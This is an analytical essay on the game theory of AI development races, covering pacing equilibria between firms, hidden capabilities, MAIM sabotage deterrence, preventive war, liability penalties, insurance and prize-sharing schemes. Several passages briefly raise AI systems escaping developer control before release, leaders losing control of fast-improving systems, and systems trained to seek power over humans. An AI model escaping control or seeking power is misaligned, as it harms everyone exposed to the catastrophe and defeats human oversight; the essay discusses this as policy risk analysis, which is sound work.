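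The two strategies depend only on where the firms stand now. Firms can also respond to past behavior by threatening to race forever once either of them stops pacing, as in the RAND game with several rounds. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing for more general profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g) times the smallest proportional gain from a firm's own progress. The threat is believable because racing is a best reply to racing. It sustains pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every capability level the firms will pass through.

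But cooperation between firms isn't always safe. If they are patient enough (δ + λ below α) and the hazard is between the cutoffs, they can take turns in equilibrium, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that, in every equilibrium of this kind, firms that start level at safety always race if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and they discount heavily enough. In the example, this result would apply only if the discount rate and the effective hazard added up to more than 50 per cent a year.

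A further result caps the probability of disaster by any given date, provided that safety advances at more than half of full speed and the discount rate is above α. A firm can always guarantee itself the value of racing. If it pauses instead, its rival can wait for safety and then pace, and will accept nothing worse. Because a disaster would end both firms' profits, the rival's interest in surviving also protects the firm that paused. Pausing may therefore guarantee a firm more than racing does, and a higher guarantee at later dates raises the guarantee at earlier ones. No equilibrium can be so risky that it leaves the firms with less than their guarantees.

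The ceiling on risk isn't always reassuring. The proof gives the firm that pauses only a fraction, (δ − α) / (δ + β), of its rival's payoff, and this fraction is small when δ is close to α. If pausing can't guarantee a firm more than racing would, the ceiling equals the risk of an outright race.

### When capabilities are hidden

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress at once, but in practice companies use AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, during which a new capability is invisible to the rival, earns nothing and endangers nobody. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the example, with a constant hazard, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing still holds.

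| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 11% | 13 months |
| 12% | 29 months |
| 14% | 7½ years |
| 15% or more | Any |

These lags depend on how much damage a rival's progress does. If that damage rises while α − β stays at 0.2, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the longest lag at a hazard of 12 per cent drops from 29 months to eight, and the hazard has to reach 25 per cent before the lag stops mattering. At every lag and every hazard, mutual racing remains a Nash equilibrium from a level start, because neither firm can lower the danger by slowing down while the other races.

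Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. They probably understate the case for disclosure because they assume that hidden systems are harmless, when a system could escape control before its developer releases it.

### When a firm cannot start again

Fudenberg and Koh had already published a harsher version of the problem two months earlier. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm races at full speed until it stops, and a firm that stops can't resume. The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an agreement would be hard to enforce. Their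 answers fit a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since in both games the players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

In this model the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and profits have the same form as before, neither goes further once the hazard reaches α. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because continuing alone is no longer worthwhile. In the running example, both stop at a hazard of 30 per cent a year, whereas two firms that could bind themselves to a common stopping point would choose 20 per cent.

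If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can also become an equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, with a discount rate of 10 per cent and a hazard of 100 per cent a year, this happens only if the news takes more than fifteen years on average to arrive. Distrust is far more dangerous. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, whatever happens, every equilibrium is a race that is certain to end in disaster.

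A modest improvement in monitoring can then make matters worse. In the same example, suppose each firm sees an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If news of whether a rival has stopped takes two and a half years on average, two rational firms can both stop at the outset, because waiting for the news would be too dangerous. If it takes one year, waiting becomes worth the risk, so each firm keeps racing to see what the other does and neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months. The example does, however, involve an extreme hazard and very little trust.

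The paper also considers a danger that continues after both firms have stopped. A firm then bears the existing risk whether or not it stops, so only the additional risk from going further can deter it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that "a hazard that is severe but flat cannot stop the race". A higher hazard even prolongs the race, because the firms have less future left to protect. This resembles the cancellation in Tan's model, where the risk remains because the rival will deploy. Here it remains because of what the firms have already built.

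In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a pause helps only because safety eventually overtakes the frontier. If safety did not improve (g = 0) and the hazard were constant, pausing with the frontier above the level of safety would never end the danger, and the firms would do better to race, however high the hazard.

### Knowing a rival's strength

Seeing how fast a rival is moving lets a firm respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that learning how capable a rival is can either ease or intensify a race, depending on how much luck affects the result. Emery, Park and Trager explained why in an earlier version of that paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Rivals have less reason to cut corners if they discover that they are far apart, because doing so is unlikely to change who wins, and more reason if they discover that they are close.

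When luck matters more, sides that know where they stand become more careful unless they are nearly tied, while a side that doesn't know keeps taking risks. Emery and colleagues think a race in which luck matters more is more realistic for AI, because progress depends on computing power, algorithms and decisions about resources, and no single measure determines who will win. They also think the Americans favored speed in the Manhattan Project partly because they were unsure how far Germany had got.

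Their players choose a level of safety once and can't react to each other, so openness can't help by making a threat possible. Fudenberg and Koh leave out the danger of discovering a near tie, since their firms have the same maximum speed and no hidden strengths. Real disclosure would show a company that its rival had sped up, but it might also show that the two were nearly tied. The danger of a near tie seems greatest when a company can cut corners faster than its rival can respond.

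*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives another reason to hold back. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, a state in that race can learn more by waiting, so it may be better placed to use the technology later. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, by contrast, firms make the same progress on safety however fast they go. According to Emery and colleagues, a wider gap between the rivals in the Stafford model raises the risk of disaster if they are bitter enemies and lowers it if they are not. The Stafford model assumes that each side knows the other's capabilities, so it can't show how secrecy affects the decision to wait.

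### Adjustable speed or a single leap

The table sets the assumptions of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* beside Tan's.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether to deploy, once and for all | A speed, which can change at any time |
| Reward | A prize that goes almost entirely to the leader | Profits that both firms go on earning |
| Loss in a catastrophe | D, which can be any size | The firm's own future profits |
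| Source of danger | The deployed system | A frontier above safety |
| Progress on safety | Comes from delaying deployment | Continues at a fixed speed |
| The rival's response | None | It can speed up or slow down |

The models reach different conclusions mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms remain in business after every move. A firm that breaks away still has profits to lose when its rival retaliates by racing. In Tan's model, the leader has already won or ruined everything, so the follower has nothing left to threaten it with. The treatment of the loss doesn't explain the difference. Tan allows a far larger catastrophe and still finds no deterrence, because his player can't affect whether it happens. Safety progress isn't the main difference either, since waiting makes the world safer in both models.

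A decisive prize could therefore lead firms to stop pacing well before anyone reaches it. Firms can pace permanently only if pacing is better for them than racing at every future capability level. Suppose that, once systems came close to AGI, joint racing raised profits by 40 per cent a year instead of 20. The hazard needed to sustain pacing would double to 20 per cent. If the actual hazard were 12 per cent, both firms would know today that pacing had to end eventually, even though it is the better choice now. They might still pace for a while, but each would wonder how soon the other would start racing.

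Neither model shows how abrupt the last step will be. The adjustable-speed model fits better if companies keep earning from each new generation of systems and rivals can catch up, while Tan's model fits better if a single system could shut everyone else out. A company might face the first situation for years and then the second.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree on how far safety research has progressed, but real companies don't. A developer that believes alignment research has kept up with its models will think it is pacing, while a more worried rival watching the same progress will think the developer is racing. The rival will then start a race by carrying out the threat that was supposed to hold them both back.

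## Does an AI race have anything like a second strike?

In Tan's model, the follower has no move after the leader deploys, so the leader has nothing to fear from it. A real follower might be able to stop the leader's project before it is finished, or respond afterward with whatever forces survive the leader's victory.

### Would the first AGI bring dominance?

Tan expects the first safe AGI to dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world. The argument for expecting one is that if AI systems could do AI research, each generation would help build the next, and a small lead could grow into a large one within months. Better AI would then advance science, which would lead to better weapons.

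Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that dominance may depend on the size of the lead, not on reaching any particular level first. On their imagined scale of AI capability, a state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but might not overpower one at level 29. Being first would then be decisive only if the leader could pull far ahead before anyone responded.

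So far, leads have been short. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a follower can stay close. Copying an advance is often cheaper than making one, and a company can train its own model on a rival model's answers. A state can also steal the finished model. On a five-level security scale whose top level would keep out the best-resourced governments, people generally place AI companies at two or three.

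Soviet spies also stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that, based on this history, the philosopher Toby Ord expects even an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos to lose its key ideas, and rival teams to stay close behind.

A six-month lead could still mean much more in the future than it does now, as a defender of the sabotage proposal discussed below argued in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article. If progress speeds up, the same gap in time becomes a larger gap in capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's technological progress in a decade. At that rate, six months would bring five years of ordinary progress. But the winner would still have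 to turn its discoveries into working weapons, and factories and armies may not speed up as much as research does.

Katzke and Futerman warn that very fast progress could also make the leader lose control of its system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state has a decisive advantage only while it keeps that control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts to change the payoffs of the race. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because of doubts about dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. If its rival holds back, a state now does equally well by racing or holding back,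 but it still does better by racing if its rival races, so the slightest doubt about the rival would be enough to make it race.

Restraint becomes a real alternative only if mutual restraint is worth more to a state than winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to bring additional benefits. If those benefits raised the payoff of mutual restraint to 4, a state would hold back whenever it thought its rival was at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

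### Would the loser's nuclear weapons survive?

Even a long lead in AI might not disarm a nuclear power. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the winner would need to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to below a level it considered disastrous. That is hard to do. In the earlier nuclear example, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of disarming its rival is tempted by a prize of 4 unless it would lose more than 56 in a war. At 99 per cent, the loss would have to exceed 296. If a government would count the loss of several cities as 300, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it.

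Analysts have suggested that advanced AI might disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, making missile defence reliable, or attacking the systems that carry launch orders. Rendall and colleagues contrast these fears with the view of the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. Wildeford and Delaney also think a state could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a second-strike capability.

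Fearon's side seems to have the easier task, because the loser doesn't need to match the winner's AI. It only needs to keep a few weapons hidden or moving, and it can start preparing years before anyone builds an AGI. But nobody can be certain, and Rendall and colleagues compare trying to predict the outcome to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

AI could also weaken a nuclear second strike without destroying any missiles, by making a government lose confidence in forces that are actually safe. If the government believes that a rival's AI can find its submarines, it has less reason to wait when it sees an ambiguous warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect nuclear powers in that position to move closer to hair-trigger alert.

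### What a surviving arsenal can deter

If the loser's nuclear arsenal does survive, the winner can't conquer the loser or dictate terms to it, so winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. In the running example, with a prize of 4 and a further loss of 2 from coming second, the advantage of leading is 3.8. If a secure arsenal halved the prize and removed the further loss, that advantage would fall to 0.6. If it removed the further loss and cut the prize below 1.25, there would be no reason to race. But much of the prize may be economic, and nuclear weapons can't stop a rival from becoming rich.

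The arsenal also doesn't punish a loss of control. A leader whose system escapes has already suffered the catastrophe, and so has the follower. In theory, the follower could deter the leader by threatening a further loss if the leader loses control. In the basic example, the leader has a one-in-five chance of losing control, so a penalty of 11 would cancel its advantage of 2.2.

There is little reason to believe this threat. After an AI catastrophe, the follower would gain nothing by starting a nuclear war as well. It might not know whose system had caused the damage, and its government might no longer be functioning. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to retaliate. A surviving arsenal can therefore deter conquest, but it gives the leader almost no extra reason to be careful with AI.

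### Stopping the project first

A state that is behind could instead act before the leader deploys. In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. States would therefore threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, and each would hold back because it expected to be sabotaged if it went ahead.

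*Refining MAIM* (2025) is an essay by David Abecassis, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in a series that represents only its authors' views. It describes threatened responses that escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the other side a chance to back down.

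Unlike the catastrophe, this penalty falls only on the side that races. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops a project before deployment, and let K be any further damage that the racer suffers when that happens. Suppose the two sides are equally good at sabotage, and that nobody deploys if the project is stopped. The payoffs are then

racing: (1 − s)(πV − (1 − π)D) − I − sK

following: −(1 − s)(1 − π)D.

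The advantage of racing is

(1 − s)πV − I − sK.

D still cancels, so players fear the catastrophe no more under MAIM than in Tan's model. MAIM deters by making the prize less likely and by adding a loss that the follower doesn't share. The table uses illustrative figures, with π = 0.8 and I = 1, to show how likely sabotage must be to remove the advantage of racing.

| Value of the prize | Sabotage only stops the project | It also costs the racer 5 | It also costs the racer 20 |
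|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 27% | 9% |
| 40 | 97% | 84% | 60% |
| 400 | 99.7% | 98% | 94% |

Strategists call the first kind of threat deterrence by denial, because it makes the act likely to fail. The threats in the other two columns add deterrence by punishment. Abecassis says denial tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate, but he doubts it would be enough here. A state that expects to win permanent dominance, or fears permanent subjection, would accept a high risk of failure. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten much broader damage, which makes war more likely.

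His one point in MAIM's favour is that governments often dislike risk. A cautious leader might abandon a project that would probably fail, even if its expected payoff were still positive.

If leads in AI stay too short to bring dominance, a state gains less by racing ahead, so under MAIM a weaker threat of sabotage is enough to deter it. But its rival also has less reason to carry out that threat, because it can live with being slightly behind.

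### Seeing the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney list the features that make mutually assured destruction work and ask whether MAIM shares them, crediting some of their points to a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND. The clearest difference is that a state relying on MAIM has to respond to research that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas a nuclear state responds to a missile launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else.

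Progress in AI comes in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a confrontation. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects this process to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis thinks this leaves the response until almost the last moment. Others expect the process to be much faster, and the same systems could do ordinary programming one week and AI research the next. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of automated AI research may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers.

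Drawing the line earlier, at a dangerous capability, creates other problems. Developers themselves can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can keep improving it after training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to make the same judgement.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it needs inspections to see them. Without inspections, a state could only threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, and governments would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

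His own solution is to move the line back to making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, both of which are much easier to observe than a model's abilities. This would also delay some useful AI. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips eventually to make huge data centres unnecessary, so they think deterrence could slow AI development but not stop it permanently. The commenter who defended MAIM suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power in a few visible places to preserve their mutual vulnerability. That would require an agreement, which threats can work without.

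The rival must detect the project in time, decide to sabotage it and then succeed. In the example with a prize of 4, sabotage that does no further damage deters only if it has at least a 69 per cent chance of stopping the project. If the three steps are independent and equally likely, each must have about an 88 per cent chance of success.

### Would sabotage work?

A state relying on mutually assured destruction wants its own weapons to survive an attack. MAIM works only if both sides' AI projects remain vulnerable, but each side has an obvious reason to protect its own. Governments are likely to guard the most important projects most heavily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a project could use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses. They also note that even countries at war have carried out few cyberattacks with severe effects.

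Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. A developer that discovers interference with a model can go back to an earlier copy. He points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he knows of, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He admits the sample is small. The results of such games also depend on what their designers and players believe about sabotage.

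A delay can be useful even if it deters nobody. In Tan's formula for safety research, with λ = 0.5 per year, an extra year would raise the chance of a safe system from 80 to 88 per cent. But this assumes the developer uses the year for safety research. A developer that expects to be attacked may instead spend it on secrecy and protection, or hurry to finish before the next attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that states in this kind of contest would want AI systems that could outwit and overpower a hostile government. Training systems to seek power over some humans might make them harder for other humans to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how much this would add to the risk, since each rival state would probably train its systems to favour its own side anyway.

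If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there. The better both sides protected their projects, the more severe each side's initial threat would have to be.

### Who would carry out the threat?

An attack on an AI project could provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would doubt a Chinese threat to attack an American AI project.

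Keeping sabotage secret reduces the danger of retaliation but makes the sabotage less effective as a warning. If the victim mistakes it for a technical fault, it will start again. If the victim knows that someone attacked it but not who, it may blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney expect attribution to become harder because advanced AI could imitate another state's methods.

The would-be saboteur has to compare the risk of war with the danger of doing nothing. Suppose it is sure that its rival will otherwise deploy. With C as the further loss from coming second to a safe system, doing nothing costs πC + (1 − π)D. Suppose also that sabotage leads to war with probability w, and that war costs W. The saboteur will act if

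s(πC + (1 − π)D) > wW.

Here D does not cancel, because successful sabotage prevents the catastrophe. The table shows the highest risk of war that the saboteur would accept if sabotage has an even chance of working and war means a loss of 40. Again, the numbers are only illustrative.

| Loss from a catastrophe (D) | Loss from defeat (C) | Highest acceptable risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% |
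| 20 | 20 | 25% |
| 200 | 0 | 50% |

A worse catastrophe thus makes the threat of sabotage more credible, because it can frighten a rival into stopping a player determined to lead, even though it may not frighten that player. This seems to be MAIM's best answer to Tan, and it works even if the leader thinks the danger is small.

Whether a rival would act depends on what it believes. A government that thought the system was safe would act only out of fear of defeat, and one that dismissed superintelligence as science fiction wouldn't act at all. Wildeford and Delaney think it quite possible that states won't recognize the danger in time, or won't be confident enough to risk a war over it. They add that people regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

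Hendrycks and Khoja answer these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They reject the claim that powerful states lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures. They also argue that even a country's allies would have reason to worry if it let AI systems design their successors with little supervision, because a loss of control would threaten them too. This strengthens the case that more than one state would want to stop such a project, but it doesn't show that any of them would risk war to do it.

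The critics and defenders are partly arguing about different claims. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney 2025) treats MAIM as a forecast that countries will use force to stop their rivals. The commenter who defended MAIM conceded that the original proposal could have been clearer about whether it was a description or a policy recommendation. The forecast depends on governments recognizing the danger without prompting, whereas the policy requires them to agree on what they would attack and say so in advance, because rivals can't be deterred by a threat they haven't heard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM works only if the main powers already believe in it.

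### From sabotage to preventive war

A state might go beyond sabotage and launch a preventive attack, starting a war because it fears what a stronger rival could do later. This differs from preemption, in which the attacker expects the rival to strike soon.

In the first nuclear example, a state with only a 10 per cent chance of disarming its rival expected a payoff of −18.6 from striking first. An AI race could make peace look worse than that. If the state values defeat and catastrophe at −20 each, letting its rival deploy its AI also has a payoff of −20. The state would then choose war if it were more than 93 per cent sure that the rival would otherwise deploy, assuming that war would stop the rival's project. A secure nuclear balance could therefore break down even though neither side's forces had become more vulnerable.

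Few governments will ever be that sure, or think defeat that terrible. Rendall and colleagues, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless. Policymakers may not believe in superintelligence until they see it, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme.

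But Rendall and colleagues don't rule it out. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would add to the tension over Taiwan's status and could help turn a crisis there into a war.

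Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors, who think it likely, at one extreme and a 2025 paper by Burdette and colleagues at the other. No state has faced the choice of whether to start such a conflict, so the disagreement rests mostly on judgements about how leaders would see that choice.

### Reassurance instead of threats

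To make a preventive attack less tempting, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive advantage. They call this policy "restraint", although it does not require slower AI development. Adversaries' concern also extends to private companies. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing AI as a sign of American state power.

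A promise is hard to believe when keeping it would mean giving up world dominance. A government can stake its reputation on a public commitment, but it may care much less about its reputation once no one can challenge it. Spending money to show good faith doesn't separate honest states from aggressive ones, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from not being attacked before it is ready. The government's intentions might also change if new leaders take office or if power changes the current ones.

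Patell and Guest see more potential in arrangements that would make the promise costly to break. For instance, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it attacked another country's sovereignty, but the deposit might seem small compared with the gains from dominance. A stronger guarantee would be to build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack. But nobody knows how to make systems refuse reliably, and adversaries would need to be sure that the United States had no secret systems without that limit.

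Complete reassurance may not be necessary, though. To expect domination, an adversary would have to believe that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then use it against them. An adversary that gives each an even chance would put the danger of domination at one in eight. A commitment that halved its estimate for the third would reduce the perceived danger to one in sixteen.

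Reassurance lowers C, the loss that a state expects from coming second to a safe system. In the running example with D = 20, reducing C from 20 to 5 cuts the advantage of leading from 18.2 to 6.2. It also cuts the risk of war that a saboteur would accept, from 25 to 10 per cent. The second effect makes war less likely, but it also weakens the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on, because rivals who fear domination less will risk less to stop the leader.

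A promise not to abuse an AI system doesn't help if nobody can control the system, so a rival that puts D at 200 would still accept a high risk of war to stop a reckless project. To reassure that rival, the leader would have to show that its system was safe.

### Opposite lessons from the same history

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many critics think the two technologies are too different for nuclear history to be a useful guide. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

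Two proposals apply the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI data centres but disagree about which act to deter. Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the same infrastructure has to stay open to attack. Baum and colleagues' proposal would protect AI projects even if they were reckless. MAIM could stop a reckless project, but only if states were willing to attack facilities that their rivals had threatened war to defend.

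## Can the payoffs be changed so that the catastrophe deters?

Sabotage lowers the payoff from racing for one side only, but the saboteur may have to risk war. A law or a treaty might lower that payoff more safely. Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs: penalizing only the leader and giving the follower a share of the prize.

### A penalty for the leader

Suppose a regulator charges the leader a penalty P if its system proves uncontrollable. With S = 0, the leader's payoff becomes

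L = πV − (1 − π)(D + P) − I.

The follower's payoff is still −(1 − π)D. Subtracting one from the other removes D but leaves P, so leading beats following only if

V > (I + (1 − π)P) / π.

This equals the planner's threshold, (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π, when P = 2D. In the running example, a penalty of 40 raises the racers' threshold from 1.25 to 11.25. (This figure and those computed from the example below are again only illustrations.)

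Economists usually want a polluter to pay for the harm it does to others, which here is D, or 20. That penalty would be enough for a developer without a rival, because it already fears its own loss of 20. But a racer expects to suffer that loss whoever deploys, so the penalty has to equal both players' losses, or 40. A penalty of 20 would raise the racers' threshold only to 6.25. If eight other countries would also lose 20 each, the penalty would have to be 200.

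Tan writes that a penalty of 2D essentially eliminates the suicide region. That penalty stops deployments that would leave the two players worse off together, but the leader can still expect a loss. With a prize of 12 and a penalty of 40, the leader expects −3.4 and the follower −4, so each player would still rather lead. The planner approves the deployment because whoever receives the penalty gains what the leader loses.

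D is still missing from the racers' threshold. If the true damage from the catastrophe were 200, a penalty of 40 would leave the threshold at 11.25, although the planner would want 101.25. The players respond to the regulator's estimate of the damage, and their own fear of the catastrophe still makes no difference.

### When does the leader pay?

Tan wants the developer to deposit the money with an independent custodian before deployment and to forfeit the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. His equation, however, applies the penalty only after a failure. A guaranteed loss of 8 equals the expected loss from a one-in-five chance of losing 40, so a deposit of 8 would be enough to produce the threshold of 11.25. A guaranteed loss of 40 would raise the threshold to 51.25.

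Tan also writes that the developer gets its deposit back only after a safe deployment. The equation may therefore describe a developer that has a certificate and loses its deposit only if the system fails. Developers would then have a strong reason to seek certificates, but the benefit would depend on the certifier's skill. At a prize of 4, the planner wants about a 93 per cent chance of safety, and nobody yet knows how to tell a system that safe from one with an 80 per cent chance.

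Early payment matters because a penalty due after human extinction deters nobody. No court would be left to collect it, and the developer would have no use for the deposit. If only half of all failures were survivable, a penalty charged after failure would have to be 80 to deter as much as a penalty of 40 that could be collected after every failure.

Tan replies that a developer can't know in advance which kind of failure it risks. The same misalignment could cause either, so precautions against one also protect against the other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that, although nobody can sell insurance against extinction, work that prevents lesser catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two are correlated. This seems reasonable if the risk comes from general carelessness, but less so if it comes from a flaw that appears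 only in very powerful systems.

A successful leader might also take its deposit back, because no custodian could refuse if the leader's system made it dominant. The leader would then lose the deposit only if its system failed, so the deposit would have to be 40 again instead of 8.

### Who could pay?

Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and treats the 2D rule as a direction to move in. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe. Any damages beyond its assets don't affect it. In the example, a leader that can lose at most 5 has a threshold of 2.5, so it would still race for a prize of 4. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of an AI company's damages if they were about $20 billion, but a global catastrophe could cost far more.

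*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) describes a scheme, which it still calls hypothetical, for insuring larger losses. AI companies would insure each other through a jointly owned insurer. Catastrophe bonds would pass some of the risk to investors, who would lose their money if a specified disaster happened. If a company went bankrupt, the rest of the industry might have to pay what that company still owed.

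Such arrangements would help victims, but they could also bring the cancellation back. If the follower had to pay a quarter of a penalty of 40, the threshold would fall from 11.25 to 6.25. If the two players split the penalty equally, it would become another shared loss, and the threshold would fall to 1.25. An insurer could avoid this by charging riskier companies more. A catastrophe bond restrains a developer only through its price. A price of 8 for covering a loss of 40 would restore the threshold of 11.25, but investors would have to judge the risk correctly.

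*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also mentions the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal to use punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. After a near miss, a court would charge the company for the catastrophe it had risked, since the courts might not survive the catastrophe itself. If a reckless leader had a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident first, damages of 16 for that accident would deter it as much as a penalty of 40 for the catastrophe. Others want to limit punitive damages to make the risk easier to insure.

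A state is harder to penalize than a company, since no court can force a powerful government to pay. It may also have more to lose by coming second. With a prize of 4, the penalty needed to remove the advantage of leading rises from 11 to 91 if coming second brings a further loss of 20. Tan concedes that a leader might consider dominance worth the loss of its deposit.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's second remedy gives the follower a share S of the prize. Each unit of prize that changes hands reduces the leader's payoff and raises the follower's, so sharing narrows the gap between them twice over. To find the share that gives the planner's threshold, Tan sets

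I / ((1 − 2S)π) = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π.

Solving for S gives

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example, this is 4/9, or 0.44. It rises to 0.494 if D is 200 and approaches one half as D grows.

Tan doesn't mention an advantage that sharing has over the penalty. At S*, the survival threshold is also 11.25. The leader and follower both expect a payoff of exactly 0 at that threshold, so neither is racing merely to avoid a worse loss. A developer without a rival would also wait for the same prize as the planner, whereas a penalty of 40 would make it wait for a prize of 16.25.

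But the follower has to believe it will be paid. The table shows the preemption threshold if both players equally doubt that the winner will keep its promise.

| Chance that the winner pays | Promised share of 0.44 (right for D = 20) | Promised share of 0.494 (right for D = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 11.25 | 101.25 |
| 90% | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the catastrophe is worse, the winner needs to promise only a slightly larger share, but the follower needs to trust that promise far more. When D is 200, a one-in-ten chance that the winner breaks its promise removes almost nine-tenths of the protection. The winner would also have the best opportunity to break it, since the follower might have no way left to enforce it.

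Sharing profits can't always remove the incentive to lead either. If coming second to a safe system brings a further loss of 2, leading is still better by 0.6 even when the profits are split equally. A government that fears subjection would want a share of control over the system as well as its profits.

### What would a windfall clause do?

Tan suggests a "windfall clause" to share the prize, and describes it as a treaty that guarantees the second mover a payment. But O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues originally proposed, in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), that AI companies voluntarily promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. They suggested 1 per cent of the world's economic output as a rough threshold for such profits.

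A donation to everyone barely affects the race, because it goes to the world whichever company wins. Its benefits therefore cancel just as the shared catastrophe does, however much the players value them. If the leader gives away a fraction w of the prize, the threshold is

I / ((1 − w)π).

Donating half the prize raises the threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5. If half went to the rival instead, nobody would have a reason to go first.

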